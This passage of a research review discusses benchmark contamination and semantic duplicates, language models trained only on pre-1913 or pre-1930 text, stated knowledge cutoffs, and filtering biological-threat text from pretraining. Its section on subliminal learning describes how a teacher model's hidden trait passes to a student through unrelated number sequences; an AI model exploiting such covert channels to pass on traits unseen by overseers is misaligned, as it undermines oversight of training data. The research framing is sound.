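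Leaving lawful quotations of the chorus in the training data is a problem for near access-freeness, because the safe model could learn the chorus from them. The actual model could then recite it as often as the safe model does without violating the inequality. Cohen quotes the reply from Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann that it is no defence "that you would have copied the work from somewhere else".

Bogen and colleagues reject the same defence when a company bases it on a retrained model. The company may argue that Astley's own lyrics page didn't cause the output, because a model retrained without the page still produces the chorus. But that model may have learned the chorus from other copies, or from quotations that were lawful where they appeared, so its output is not independent creation. The plaintiff's opposite argument, that the chorus disappeared when the company removed the page, isn't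 conclusive either, because with a single retrained model the random seed may have caused the change.

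## Benchmark questions that return in other words

Copyright usually lets people reuse the ideas in a work if they don't copy its wording. With a benchmark, the ideas matter more than the wording, because a model that has learned how to solve a question can answer it however it is phrased.

People read a benchmark score as evidence about questions outside the benchmark. If a model solves 60 percent of 257 short programming tasks, and the tasks are a fair sample of their kind, it would probably solve between 54 and 66 percent of an unlimited supply of similar tasks. This calculation assumes that the model is no more familiar with the 257 tasks than with the others. If the questions and answers were in the training data, the score may partly measure memory. Developers therefore search their training data for test questions and remove any they find, a process called decontamination.

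### How developers look for test questions

*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a report on six open language models, describes a typical search. A program splits each benchmark item into a question, an answer and any accompanying passage, and indexes every run of eight tokens. When a training document contains one of these runs, the program extends the match token by token and scores the overlap. Rare runs add more to the score, and shorter benchmark items require a closer match. The developers deleted every document that scored 0.85 or higher, 88,625 in the main count, and most of the matches were nearly exact copies. They state that the search will not find paraphrased or translated questions.

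Developers have known for years that string matching can miss reworded benchmark questions. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) used it to remove problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, from training data, but warned that people post rewordings online that are hard to detect. With a small training set, developers can also compare meanings. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) did so for 1,535 training tasks and 3,251 test items, or about five million possible pairs. A web corpus has far too many documents to compare every pair this way.

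### Searching for the same task

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's published training data for benchmark questions restated in other words. They count a training item x as a semantic duplicate of a test item t if a model that learns to solve x can then also solve t.

A training exercise can duplicate a test task without the reverse being true. MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks for beginners, includes a task to check whether two lists have any element in common. A training exercise to find all the common elements duplicates it, since anyone who can find them can also tell whether there are any. If the two tasks were swapped, the training exercise would not count as a duplicate, because knowing how to check for a common element is not enough to find all of them.

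To find candidates, Spiesberger and colleagues used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For two lists u and v, the cosine similarity is

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

They embedded all the data from Olmo 3's later training stages and a random 1 percent of its pretraining data. For each test question, they took 100 candidates from each of five datasets, drawn from the closest 0.1 percent. They used Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether each candidate was a duplicate, and the more capable Gemini 3 Pro to review the pairs that Flash flagged.

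Every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate, as did 76 percent of the 468 problems from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. The CodeForces figure drops to 28 percent if only the closest match to each problem is checked.

Spiesberger and colleagues then ran published decontamination methods on the duplicates they had found. The most effective one, a search for matching 50-character strings that OpenAI used for GPT-4, removed 6.5 percent of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3 percent of the MBPP ones. Together, the methods removed 10.9 and 0.6 percent. However, Olmo's developers had already decontaminated this data, so the test covered only duplicates that a similar filter had missed. The same methods would probably catch a larger share in unfiltered data.

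To check the first judge, the researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand. The judge recognised at least 96 percent of the pairs they labelled as the same task, but when the training task was more general than the test task, it missed 30.4 percent of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5 percent of the MBPP pairs. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5 percent of non-duplicates. Because it missed more than it wrongly accepted, the researchers describe their figures as lower bounds.

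That is convincing for MBPP, where about 40 percent of the candidates were duplicates, far more than such errors could produce. It is less convincing for CodeForces, where the judges confirmed 1,150 pairs. That is about 2.5 per problem out of as many as 500 candidates, or about half a percent, and 190 hand-labelled pairs are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of that size. The second judge should have removed some errors, but its instructions were looser than the definition. They allowed it to accept a training problem that gave significant insight into a major part of the test problem, which may not be enough to solve it. The true share for CodeForces could be above or below 76 percent.

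### Training on half of a benchmark

To test whether duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each benchmark in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or duplicates of one half. They then tested it on the original questions from both halves and on a control benchmark from a related area. They call it shallow generalization if scores rise on the unseen half but not on the control.

One of the benchmarks was MuSR, a set of 250 murder mysteries that a program generates from trees of facts. To make a duplicate, the researchers generated a new story from the same tree, sometimes after changing clues that did not affect the answer. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote a worked solution for each training item. These are the accuracies, in percent:

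| Fine-tuning data | MuSR, seen half | MuSR, unseen half | MBPP, seen half | MBPP, unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.0 | – | 46.4 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 63.0 | 48.8 |
| Semantic duplicates | 85.7 to 87.5 | 86.0 to 87.9 | 55.1 | 53.6 |
| Similar texts that are not duplicates | – | 65.3 to 68.6 | – | 48.8 |

On MuSR, training on a mystery's own duplicates improved accuracy on that mystery no more than training on duplicates of other mysteries. Removing one mystery's duplicates and retraining would presumably hardly change the model's accuracy on it, but removing all the mysteries from the training data would lower accuracy by about 20 points. Most of the gain therefore came from practice with this kind of puzzle, perhaps including the teacher's way of solving it. With a weaker teacher, GPT-4.1 mini, accuracy rose only to about 82 percent.

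Results differed on ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic grid puzzles. Training on exact copies of half the puzzles raised accuracy from 36.9 percent to 48.4 percent on that half and 43.4 percent on the unseen half. Training on reworded puzzles barely helped, and one combination of changes lowered accuracy to about 28 percent. The starting model, Olmo 3, was already contaminated, because at least 49.5 percent of the test set appeared word for word in its reinforcement-learning data. Its developers have since fixed the error.

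Similar texts that were not duplicates produced no clear gain on MuSR or MBPP, and they lowered accuracy on ZebraLogic to 22.9 percent. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that being on the same topic is not enough. But the closest texts to MuSR in the corpus had a similarity of only about 0.4, and none resembled a MuSR mystery. The MuSR result therefore shows only that loosely related text doesn't help. This comparison did not test new mysteries of the same kind, and the unseen half of the benchmark suggests that those help a great deal.

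The researchers acknowledge that their control benchmarks were weak. The control for MuSR was TrueDetective, on which Olmo 3 scored 28 percent when guessing would give about 24. A model could get better at detective stories and still fail a test this hard. The control for ZebraLogic was a set of science questions. The control for MBPP was HumanEval, another set of Python tasks. Accuracy on HumanEval rose from 55.3 to 67.0 percent after training on semantic duplicates, a bigger rise than on MBPP itself, which looks more like better programming than shallow generalization.

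In a further experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues tried to match the amount of duplication in real training data. If 40 percent of the closest 0.1 percent of texts are duplicates, each MBPP question has about four duplicates per 10,000 training examples. They applied this rate to MuSR, replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries. After ten passes through the data, these were the results:

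| Model | Unseen half, no duplicates | Unseen half, with duplicates | Gain on unseen half | Gain on seen half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 11.4 points | 16.9 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 9.9 points | 13.2 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 11.4 points | 15.3 points |

All three models gained 10 to 11 points on the unseen questions, and a question's own duplicates added only another three to six. The estimate for unseen questions has already fallen considerably from the 13 to 19 points given in an earlier abstract of the same work, on the page *soft contamination*.

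The "natural" rate of duplicates also depends on the benchmark. It comes from beginners' programming tasks, which are common on the web, and the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR. The models went through the data ten times, which gave them plenty of practice. After five passes, the duplicates had made no difference to Olmo's accuracy on the unseen half. Part of its later advantage over the model trained without duplicates came from that model getting worse.

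### Practising the kind of question

Practising the kind of task a benchmark tests can raise a model's score even if no test question, in any wording, is in its training data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task and regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They compared 56 models and found that, after adjusting for the computation used in training, those trained after November 2023 scored higher than earlier models by 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and by 19 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

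They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks and 600,000 mathematics problems. Older models improved far more than newer ones, and the gap between them disappeared.

Another test separated knowledge of the subject from skill with the format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues scored MMLU by the probability a model assigned to each answer, without showing it a list of options, the newer models no longer had a clear lead. On two other benchmarks, the newer models led only after the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's format. Memorized test questions can't easily explain this pattern, because only the format changed.

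A benchmark can influence a model even when none of its questions enter the corpus, if developers choose training data for its effect on the score. *Olmo 3* (2025) used a suite of 43 tasks, including translations of MBPP into 17 programming languages, to guide decisions during development. It held out four other benchmarks to check whether the model had been tuned too closely to the suite. Deleting documents can't undo this kind of influence, because the reference model's developers would have to make their choices without seeing the scores.

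Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same practice before the test instead of looking for a model that has had none. They compare this to altitude training, which Olympic organisers allowed all athletes to do after the 1968 Games in Mexico City. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt recommend the method as a default for benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025). Giving models the same practice makes comparisons between them fairer, but the scores no longer show how well any model would do without it.

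### An exercise on flattening a list

One MBPP task asks for a function that flattens a nested list, turning [1, [2, 3], [[4], 5]] into [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. Olmo 3's training data contains a function that does this by calling itself on each inner list, while the benchmark's solution keeps track of the lists it still has to open. The two programs do the same thing but share very little text. Flattening a list is a standard exercise, so someone probably wrote the training version without knowing about MBPP.

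The argument for calling this an exposure is that the model learns the same thing whatever the exercise's author intended. A model that has learned the exercise doesn't need to work out a method during the test. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) takes this view, arguing that contamination includes any semantically close material that points the model to the right answer, such as discussions or fragments of solutions.

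The counterargument is that anyone who learns to program does so by practising on similar problems. A student who has practised adding fractions hasn't cheated when the exam includes a sum with fractions. MBPP samples basic programming skills, so exercises in those skills will inevitably resemble its questions. The rise on HumanEval supports this view because it suggests that training on MBPP duplicates taught the model something useful for other tasks.

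*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) suggests that a new test differs enough from one in the training data if connecting the two is harder than solving the new one. By this standard, the flattening exercise probably counts as an exposure, because the connection is obvious. Another pair that the judges accepted probably doesn't count. The test asks for the largest difference between the numbers of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string, and the training exercise asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list. Replacing each 0 with +1 and each 1 with −1 turns the test into the training exercise, but noticing this is most of the difficulty of the test.

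However, the standard depends on who is taking the test. A capable programmer can write the flattening function as quickly as they can remember an old exercise, so for them even that pair might count as different enough. Where the line is drawn affects a large share of the duplicates. When Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model sort them, 63 percent of the CodeForces duplicates and 43 percent of the MBPP duplicates used the same algorithm for a differently stated problem. Plain paraphrases in the same language made up only 10 and 19 percent, respectively.

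If training on an exercise written independently of MBPP counts as ordinary learning, the reference model's corpus has to exclude only the benchmark's questions and solutions, and any copies, translations or rewordings of them. Building that corpus would require knowing where each text came from, but very little text would have to be removed.

If the exercise itself counts as exposure, the reference model has to be trained without anything that teaches the task, in any programming language, including larger programs that flatten a list as one step. If each of 257 tasks has four duplicates per 10,000 examples, this could mean removing about a tenth of the training data, or less if many texts match several tasks. The model would then have missed much of elementary programming. Its score would measure how well it could reinvent the basics, which would be interesting to know, but few people interpret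 an MBPP score that way.

Whether a reworded exercise counts as exposure should depend on what someone wants to conclude from the score. If the claim is that a model can write simple Python functions, training on the exercise is a legitimate way to learn that skill. The exercise counts as exposure if the claim is that the model can solve programming problems unlike any it has seen. Duplicates are therefore a more serious problem for CodeForces than for MBPP, even though the search found fewer of them in CodeForces, because people usually take success in a programming contest as evidence of solving new problems.

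### Why removing matching text may change nothing

Other recent work found no benefit from decontamination. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) built a multilingual corpus by translating 155 million English web documents. They searched the English originals for runs of 8 to 13 tokens from a set of benchmarks and flagged 34,969 documents, about 0.02 percent. They then trained two models with 0.6 billion weights each on the English text, one with the flagged documents and one without. The two models' scores on five benchmarks stayed close throughout training.

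But both models trained on whatever paraphrases and independently written exercises the corpus contained. If these texts raised the scores, they raised both models' scores by about the same amount, so the comparison could not show their effect. The experiment measures the effect of the matching documents, while Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect of texts that such a search misses.

The search also found little to remove for the five benchmarks in the comparison. It flagged two documents for PIQA and one for OpenBookQA. Two thirds of the flagged documents matched BoolQ, which was not in the comparison. The filter treats a run of tokens as a common phrase if it occurs ten or more times in the corpus, so it would not remove a test question that many sites had copied.

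A few exact copies may have little effect on a small model. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 to 344 million weights on web text plus 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Models trained with ten copies or fewer scored about the same as those trained with none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum. But when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell back to almost zero, no matter how many copies had been added.

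This is compatible with the MuSR result, where training on one half of the benchmark helped with the other, because the models were very different. Schaeffer and colleagues' models could solve almost no mathematics without the copies, so they could do little with a solution except memorize it. Olmo 3 already solved two thirds of the mysteries and trained on worked solutions that it could apply to new mysteries.

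Idahl and colleagues did find signs that their translated corpus was close to the benchmarks in meaning. They embedded benchmark questions together with documents from that corpus and from a corpus of text originally written in each language. For ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, 82 percent of the nearest documents came from the translated corpus, compared with the 50 percent an even split would give. They note that this doesn't show what caused their models' higher scores, and the null result for merely similar texts is another reason for caution.

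So the two sets of results are compatible, but semantic duplicates in pretraining data could matter much less than they did in fine-tuning. To find out, someone would have to remove them from a corpus and train a model from scratch, which Spiesberger and colleagues say nobody has tried. The experiment would also need a control model trained without an equal amount of other programming text, to separate the effect of losing the duplicates from the effect of having less code to learn from.

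## Models meant to know nothing after 1913 or 1930

In every case so far, someone had to decide which texts count as copies of the target. A cutoff date seems to make that unnecessary. If the target is everything written after 1913, the reduced corpus is all the older text, and nobody in 1913 could have paraphrased the news of 1914. Several groups have trained language models from scratch this way, and one of their main difficulties has been finding out when each text was written.

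Forecasters want such models to avoid lookahead bias, their name for hindsight in a test of prediction. If an investor asks a current model to read company news from 2015 and predict which shares will rise, its answer may draw on later news about the same companies in its training data. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of models with yearly training cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. In a trading test, these models had a Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, of 0.95, while an ordinary model reached 1.76. The paper concludes that at least 54 percent of the apparent predictive power remains without hindsight. The rest may be hindsight, or the ordinary model may be better because it trained on far more text.

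Historians have a similar problem. *Who Warmed the Archives?* (2026) found that modern models overestimated the warmth described in historical texts, by an amount that changed with the century. Deleting dates and other signs of the period barely altered the trend, which suggests the models applied present-day expectations whatever the text's date. Other researchers want to know what a model can work out for itself. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

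### How later text gets into an old corpus

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-weight model, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98 percent of the text came from scanned books in Harvard's library.

Libraries add stamps, numbers and donor records to old books, and scanning projects add web addresses. Luo and colleagues wrote filters to delete these additions, along with editors' credits. They note that an earlier model of London English from 1800 to 1875 still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google". Introductions and footnotes by later editors are more harmful because they can describe how events turned out.

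Scanning software can also add modern information to old texts. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, report that conventional software makes so many errors that a model trained on its output learns only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raises this to 70 percent. Newer software, built on models that process both images and text, is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts.

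The Harvard collection may date a volume of a journal or other series to the year the series began, so volumes published after the cutoff can end up in the training data. TypewriterLM correctly dated the Czechoslovak republic to 1918, and Luo and colleagues traced the answer to a likely source, *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that started in 1882. An earlier version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which it probably learned about from a congressional journal that started in 1789.

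Even the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can carry information from after the cutoff date. It gives common strings their own tokens, so one built from modern text might have a token for "television". Luo and colleagues built their tokenizer from the old corpus.

### Teaching an old model to answer questions

A model trained only on old books continues a text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers usually correct this with instruction tuning, further training on example requests and responses. People alive today or modern models write most of those examples, so the examples can reintroduce information from after the cutoff.

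Luo and colleagues therefore took the responses from old documents and limited their vocabulary. A response y based on a source passage p is acceptable only if

every word of y is in V(p) ∪ A

V(p) is the set of words in the passage, and A is a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Any number in the response must also appear in the passage. A program rejects every response that breaks the rule, though it allows small repairs, such as rejoining a word that the scanner split.

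The rule covers only the responses. Claude Opus, a current model from Anthropic, wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, which people then reviewed. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the 1913 model on these examples to write questions for many more responses, and a language model acting as judge selected 287,860 pairs. A modern model could therefore still affect which examples were kept. Words that were common in 1913 can also express later ideas, as "second", "world" and "war" do in "Second World War".

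Other groups use a modern model to screen existing examples. He and colleagues had GPT-4.1 look for anything unavailable before 2000 and kept only the examples it passed with maximum confidence. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes a filter that keeps "timeless" text. The filter's instructions count the sentence "React 18 introduced concurrent rendering" as timeless because the fact will not go out of date. But React 18 is software from 2022, so the sentence contains information that a model with an earlier cutoff should not have.

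### Talkie and the president in 1936

Levine and colleagues trained Talkie-1930, a model with 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. To limit leakage, they filtered the corpus with an n-gram classifier they built to recognise anachronistic documents.

It missed some. When asked who was US president in 1936 and what laws he signed, Talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed the National Recovery Act, the Agricultural Adjustment Act and the Emergency Banking Act. In their text, the makers attribute this knowledge to an earlier version with 7 billion weights, but the caption under the answer names the 13-billion version. They say the larger model also knows some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. They are developing better classifiers for future versions.

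Roosevelt's name alone would prove little, because he was governor of New York in 1930 and already a possible presidential candidate, so a model could have guessed his name from older text. The laws are much stronger evidence, even though Talkie got some of their dates wrong, because a model could hardly guess the names of three laws from the 1930s.

For instruction tuning, Levine and colleagues first took examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias of the period. They then used Claude models to score Talkie's responses and to hold practice conversations with it. They acknowledge that using Claude makes Talkie's behaviour less true to the period, and report that the smaller version was "speaking in listicles" after this training.

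They call such models free of contamination "by construction". Given what Talkie knows about the 1930s, that is too strong as a general claim. It is more plausible for their programming test, since a model could not learn Python from a few leaked pages about the New Deal. Given other Python functions as examples, one of their models wrote a function to decode a simple cipher by changing a plus sign in the encoding function to a minus sign, and its other correct programs were about as simple.

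To measure the effect of the cutoff, Talkie's developers trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same design and amount of computation. Talkie did worse than the twin on tests of knowledge, and leaving out questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Scanning errors and a different mix of subjects also affect the comparison, because Talkie trained on scanned books and newspapers. A closer comparison would need a model trained on the old and new texts together.

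### Polish texts and two spellings of one book

In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) assembled 3.1 billion words of Polish dated 1800 to 1918 and trained three models on them, the largest with 349 million weights. Kocur took the dates from library catalogues and checked them by searching for later vocabulary, such as "hitler", which appeared in 331 documents, and "copyright", which appeared in 641. The checks and the removal of duplicates eliminated 3,733 documents, about 2.5 percent of the text.

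Some apparent signs of later text were false. "Stalin" appeared as a surname in the press of 1914. Scanning errors had turned the year 1289 into 1989 in an encyclopedia, and a loan made in 1908 had its final payment due in 1968. A filter that deleted every old text mentioning a later year would remove part of what people in 1908 knew and expected.

Some text written after the cutoff also got into the corpus. An online library of Polish classics files works by literary period, not by the date of the edition or translation, so the corpus included volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s. Kocur estimates that post-cutoff text from this library makes up between 0.04 and 0.38 percent of the corpus. Later text from other sources may remain if it contains no modern words or dates.

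Kocur searched for near-duplicates with MinHash, using runs of five words, and removed 418 documents. The search could not match a scan in the original spelling with a modernised edition of the same book, because the two have few runs in common. The word for "commission", for example, can be *komisya* in one and *komisja* in the other. If both editions reproduce an old text, a missed pair does little harm to the cutoff. But it can spoil a test on old documents that Kocur kept out of training, because the model may have trained on the same book in another spelling.

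### Measuring surprise

One way to test a cutoff is to measure how improbable a model finds descriptions of events from before and after it. Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. They gave the model a short introduction, followed by the event's description and year, and calculated

bits per byte = −ln P / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

P is the probability the model gives to the description and year. Dividing by ln 2 converts the result to bits, and dividing by the length in bytes allows fair comparison between models with different tokenizers. TypewriterLM averaged 1.235 bits per byte for events up to 1913 and 1.604 for later ones. For a 100-byte description, that difference means the model gives the later event a probability about a hundred billion times lower. The scores of Llama 3.1, a modern model, stayed roughly flat across the decades.

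Kocur ran a similar test on single terms, using 14 from the period and 14 from after 1918, each in a sentence written in the old style:

| Model | Period terms | Later terms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kocur's largest model | 0.886 | 3.947 | +3.061 |
| Bielik, a modern Polish model | 1.390 | 1.263 | −0.127 |

Kocur had also used some of the later terms to exclude documents. With 14 new terms, such as the Polish words for penicillin and helicopter, the difference was almost the same, at 3.110.

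These averages are good evidence that a corpus is mostly old, but they would hardly change if it included text about a handful of later events. They also depend on wording. "Second world war" in Polish scored only 0.73 bits per byte under Kocur's model because each word was ordinary, while NKWD, the Polish abbreviation for the Soviet secret police, scored 8.17.

### Asking about the events directly

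Luo and colleagues also asked models whether they knew each event and when it happened. They dropped events whose descriptions contained a year, then those that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a modern model, could not answer correctly, which left 1,744. Under the strict rule, a response needed the right year and some correct detail beyond the question. The relaxed rule required only the detail. These are the results for instruction-tuned versions, except for TimeCapsuleLLM, the London model:

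| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, strict | Later events, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

TimeCapsuleLLM recalled none of the later events, but it also failed on the earlier ones, so this result is almost no evidence about what its corpus contains. TypewriterLM correctly recalled one of 1,168 later events under the strict rule. If it recalls leaked events as often as earlier ones, about 6 percent of the time, around 16 of the later events were in its training data. The real number could be higher, because a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents than a famous earlier one.

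Recall also depends on how well a model answers questions. Talkie recalled 2.9 percent of earlier events under the strict rule before instruction tuning and 34.5 percent afterwards. Instruction tuning may have taught it some history, but much of the information was presumably already in the model.

He and colleagues tested their models for leakage by asking them to complete lists of US presidents. They found no sign of it, and no model gave a correct answer for an election after its cutoff. However, the model with a 1999 cutoff answered "Obama" for the 2020 election, which is wrong but may be a trace of later text. The test is also weak, because all ten models with cutoffs from 2015 to 2024 failed to name Barack Obama as the president who took office in 2009. A model that can't name Obama after training on years of news about his presidency could easily fail to name a later president whose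 name had leaked into its training data.

A correct answer about a later event can also be a guess. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff was October 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping that year. The model replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The model may have seen data from after October, but newspapers that month had already discussed a possible November visit, and Paleka and colleagues accept that it could have guessed the date.

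The best evidence of exposure is therefore a detail that nobody could have predicted, traced to a document in the corpus. Wrong answers can also be evidence that a model wasn't exposed to something. Asked when the Berlin Wall fell, Kocur's model gave 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince. This suggests that the model had learned nothing about the Berlin Wall, though a single answer can't rule out a stray mention in the corpus.

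### Learning from another model's output

Talkie trained on conversations with Claude, which had trained on the modern web. Claude wrote its side of the conversations in 2026, so under a strict date rule they fall after the cutoff. It is less clear what a student model learns from such text when a filter has removed every recognisable modern fact.

Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a trait can pass between models through data with no visible connection to it, an effect they call subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the usual set-up. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tune a student model on the numbers, and the student sometimes starts naming cats as its favourite animal.

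In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, this worked mainly when the teacher and student started from the same model. A simplified calculation shows why that matters. Suppose both start with the same weights, and a small change Δ gives the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J records how the output responds to each weight. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, one small step moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

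Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves towards the teacher's change, or at least not away from it, whether the input is about cats or numbers. This argument doesn't apply if the two models start from different weights, because the same change in weights can affect each one quite differently.

Later experiments show that a shared start makes the effect much stronger but isn't strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested small Pythia models that shared their starting weights, their data order, both or neither. They first had to retrain two models, because the published ones meant to differ in starting weights did not. They counted how many students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did, and by how much those students' probability exceeded that of a matched control:

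| Shared by teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and data order | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long fine-tuning that also damaged their general language ability. Larger models show a similar gap. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports fine-tuning a Qwen student and a Llama student on a million number sequences written by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, and the Llama student in only a few percent. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student with the same base model as its teacher picked up skill at counting letters from unrelated answers, but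 a student with a different base model did not.

TypewriterLM and Talkie were both trained from scratch, so hidden signals of this kind from Claude would probably be weak. They can still learn from anything readable in Claude's text, including its style, because that doesn't require the models to have started from the same weights.

The same issue affects deletion requests. Anthropic (2026), on its Transparency Hub, lists synthetic data generated by other models among the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Suppose a company removes the writer's article from its corpus but keeps synthetic text from a teacher model that was trained on it. If the teacher summarised the article, the corpus still contains a semantic duplicate. If the teacher wrote only about other things, the article may still have slightly changed its output. A strict reference model would therefore also require retraining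 the teacher without the article and using it to generate new synthetic data.

### Stated cutoffs of current models

Developers of ordinary models often state a knowledge cutoff, but the term has no single meaning. Anthropic's *models overview* gives two dates for each model: the end of the training data, and the date up to which its knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Claude Sonnet 4.5, these are July 2025 and January 2025.

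Outside tests often suggest a different cutoff from the stated one. One method, which *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) attributes to Cheng and colleagues, measures how well a model predicts successive dated versions of the same data and takes the month it predicts best as its effective cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025) instead asks questions about dated events. It put the cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B at September 2023, although it lists OpenAI's stated date as July 2024. The model itself gave September 2021. An outside estimate can also be later than the stated date. *Re-Search* (2026) lists a stated date of about May 2025 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and an outside estimate of July 2025.

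A stated cutoff date may also cover only the first stage of training. Paleka and colleagues warn that user feedback collected later can carry some information about more recent events. The standing instructions a company gives its chatbot can too. The instructions for a Claude model with a November 2024 cutoff reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025.

Some researchers take lower scores on questions published after a model's cutoff as a sign that the model had memorized earlier ones. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) found that whether scores fall depends on the type of question. They tested eight models on multi-step problems that one of the models, o4-mini, wrote from mathematics and physics papers published before and after the models' cutoffs. Average accuracy was 2.2 points higher on problems from the later papers. When the models instead had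 to fill in words blanked out of the papers' abstracts, accuracy usually fell after the cutoff, for example from 48.1 to 42.9 percent for Llama 3.1 405B. A steady score therefore doesn't show that a model never trained on the source.

The release date is a firmer limit, because a model's weights can't reflect anything that happened after the developer fixed them. In *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent*, Huang (2026) ran a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro five times on the theory problems from the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, and it got full marks every time. Google released the model after the contest, so Huang cautions that the problems may have been in its training data.

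A model can't have trained on the writer's article if the article came out after the model's release and the developer hasn't changed the weights since. Even if the article came out before the stated cutoff, the model may not have trained on it, because the developer may never have collected the page.

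## Removing a dangerous subject

A developer who wants a model to know nothing about biological weapons has no rule comparable to a cutoff date, which works for any text of known age. Research on how viruses spread overlaps with vaccine research, which overlaps with medical advice and news about the last pandemic, so someone has to decide where the subject ends before a program can remove it.

Filtering appeals most to developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Users can usually undo the safeguards a developer adds after training with a few hundred steps of further training, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies. A model that never learned the subject would have no knowledge of it to restore. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) lists several leading developers that filter their pretraining data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Ignorance*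 that none of the developers they knew to be filtering had explained exactly what they removed.

### Where the filter drew the line

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with text about biological threats and some without. The last 50 billion tokens were a final stage with more scientific papers and practice questions. They defined the subject using WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and its 24,453 accompanying research papers. The questions range from laboratory methods to how historians tell a natural epidemic from a deliberate attack.

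O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to extract scientific terms from about 15,000 of these papers. They dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology, but the remaining 6,178 still included "bioinformatics" and "coronaviruses". Their strong filter deleted every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8 percent of the main corpus and 9 percent of the data for the final stage.

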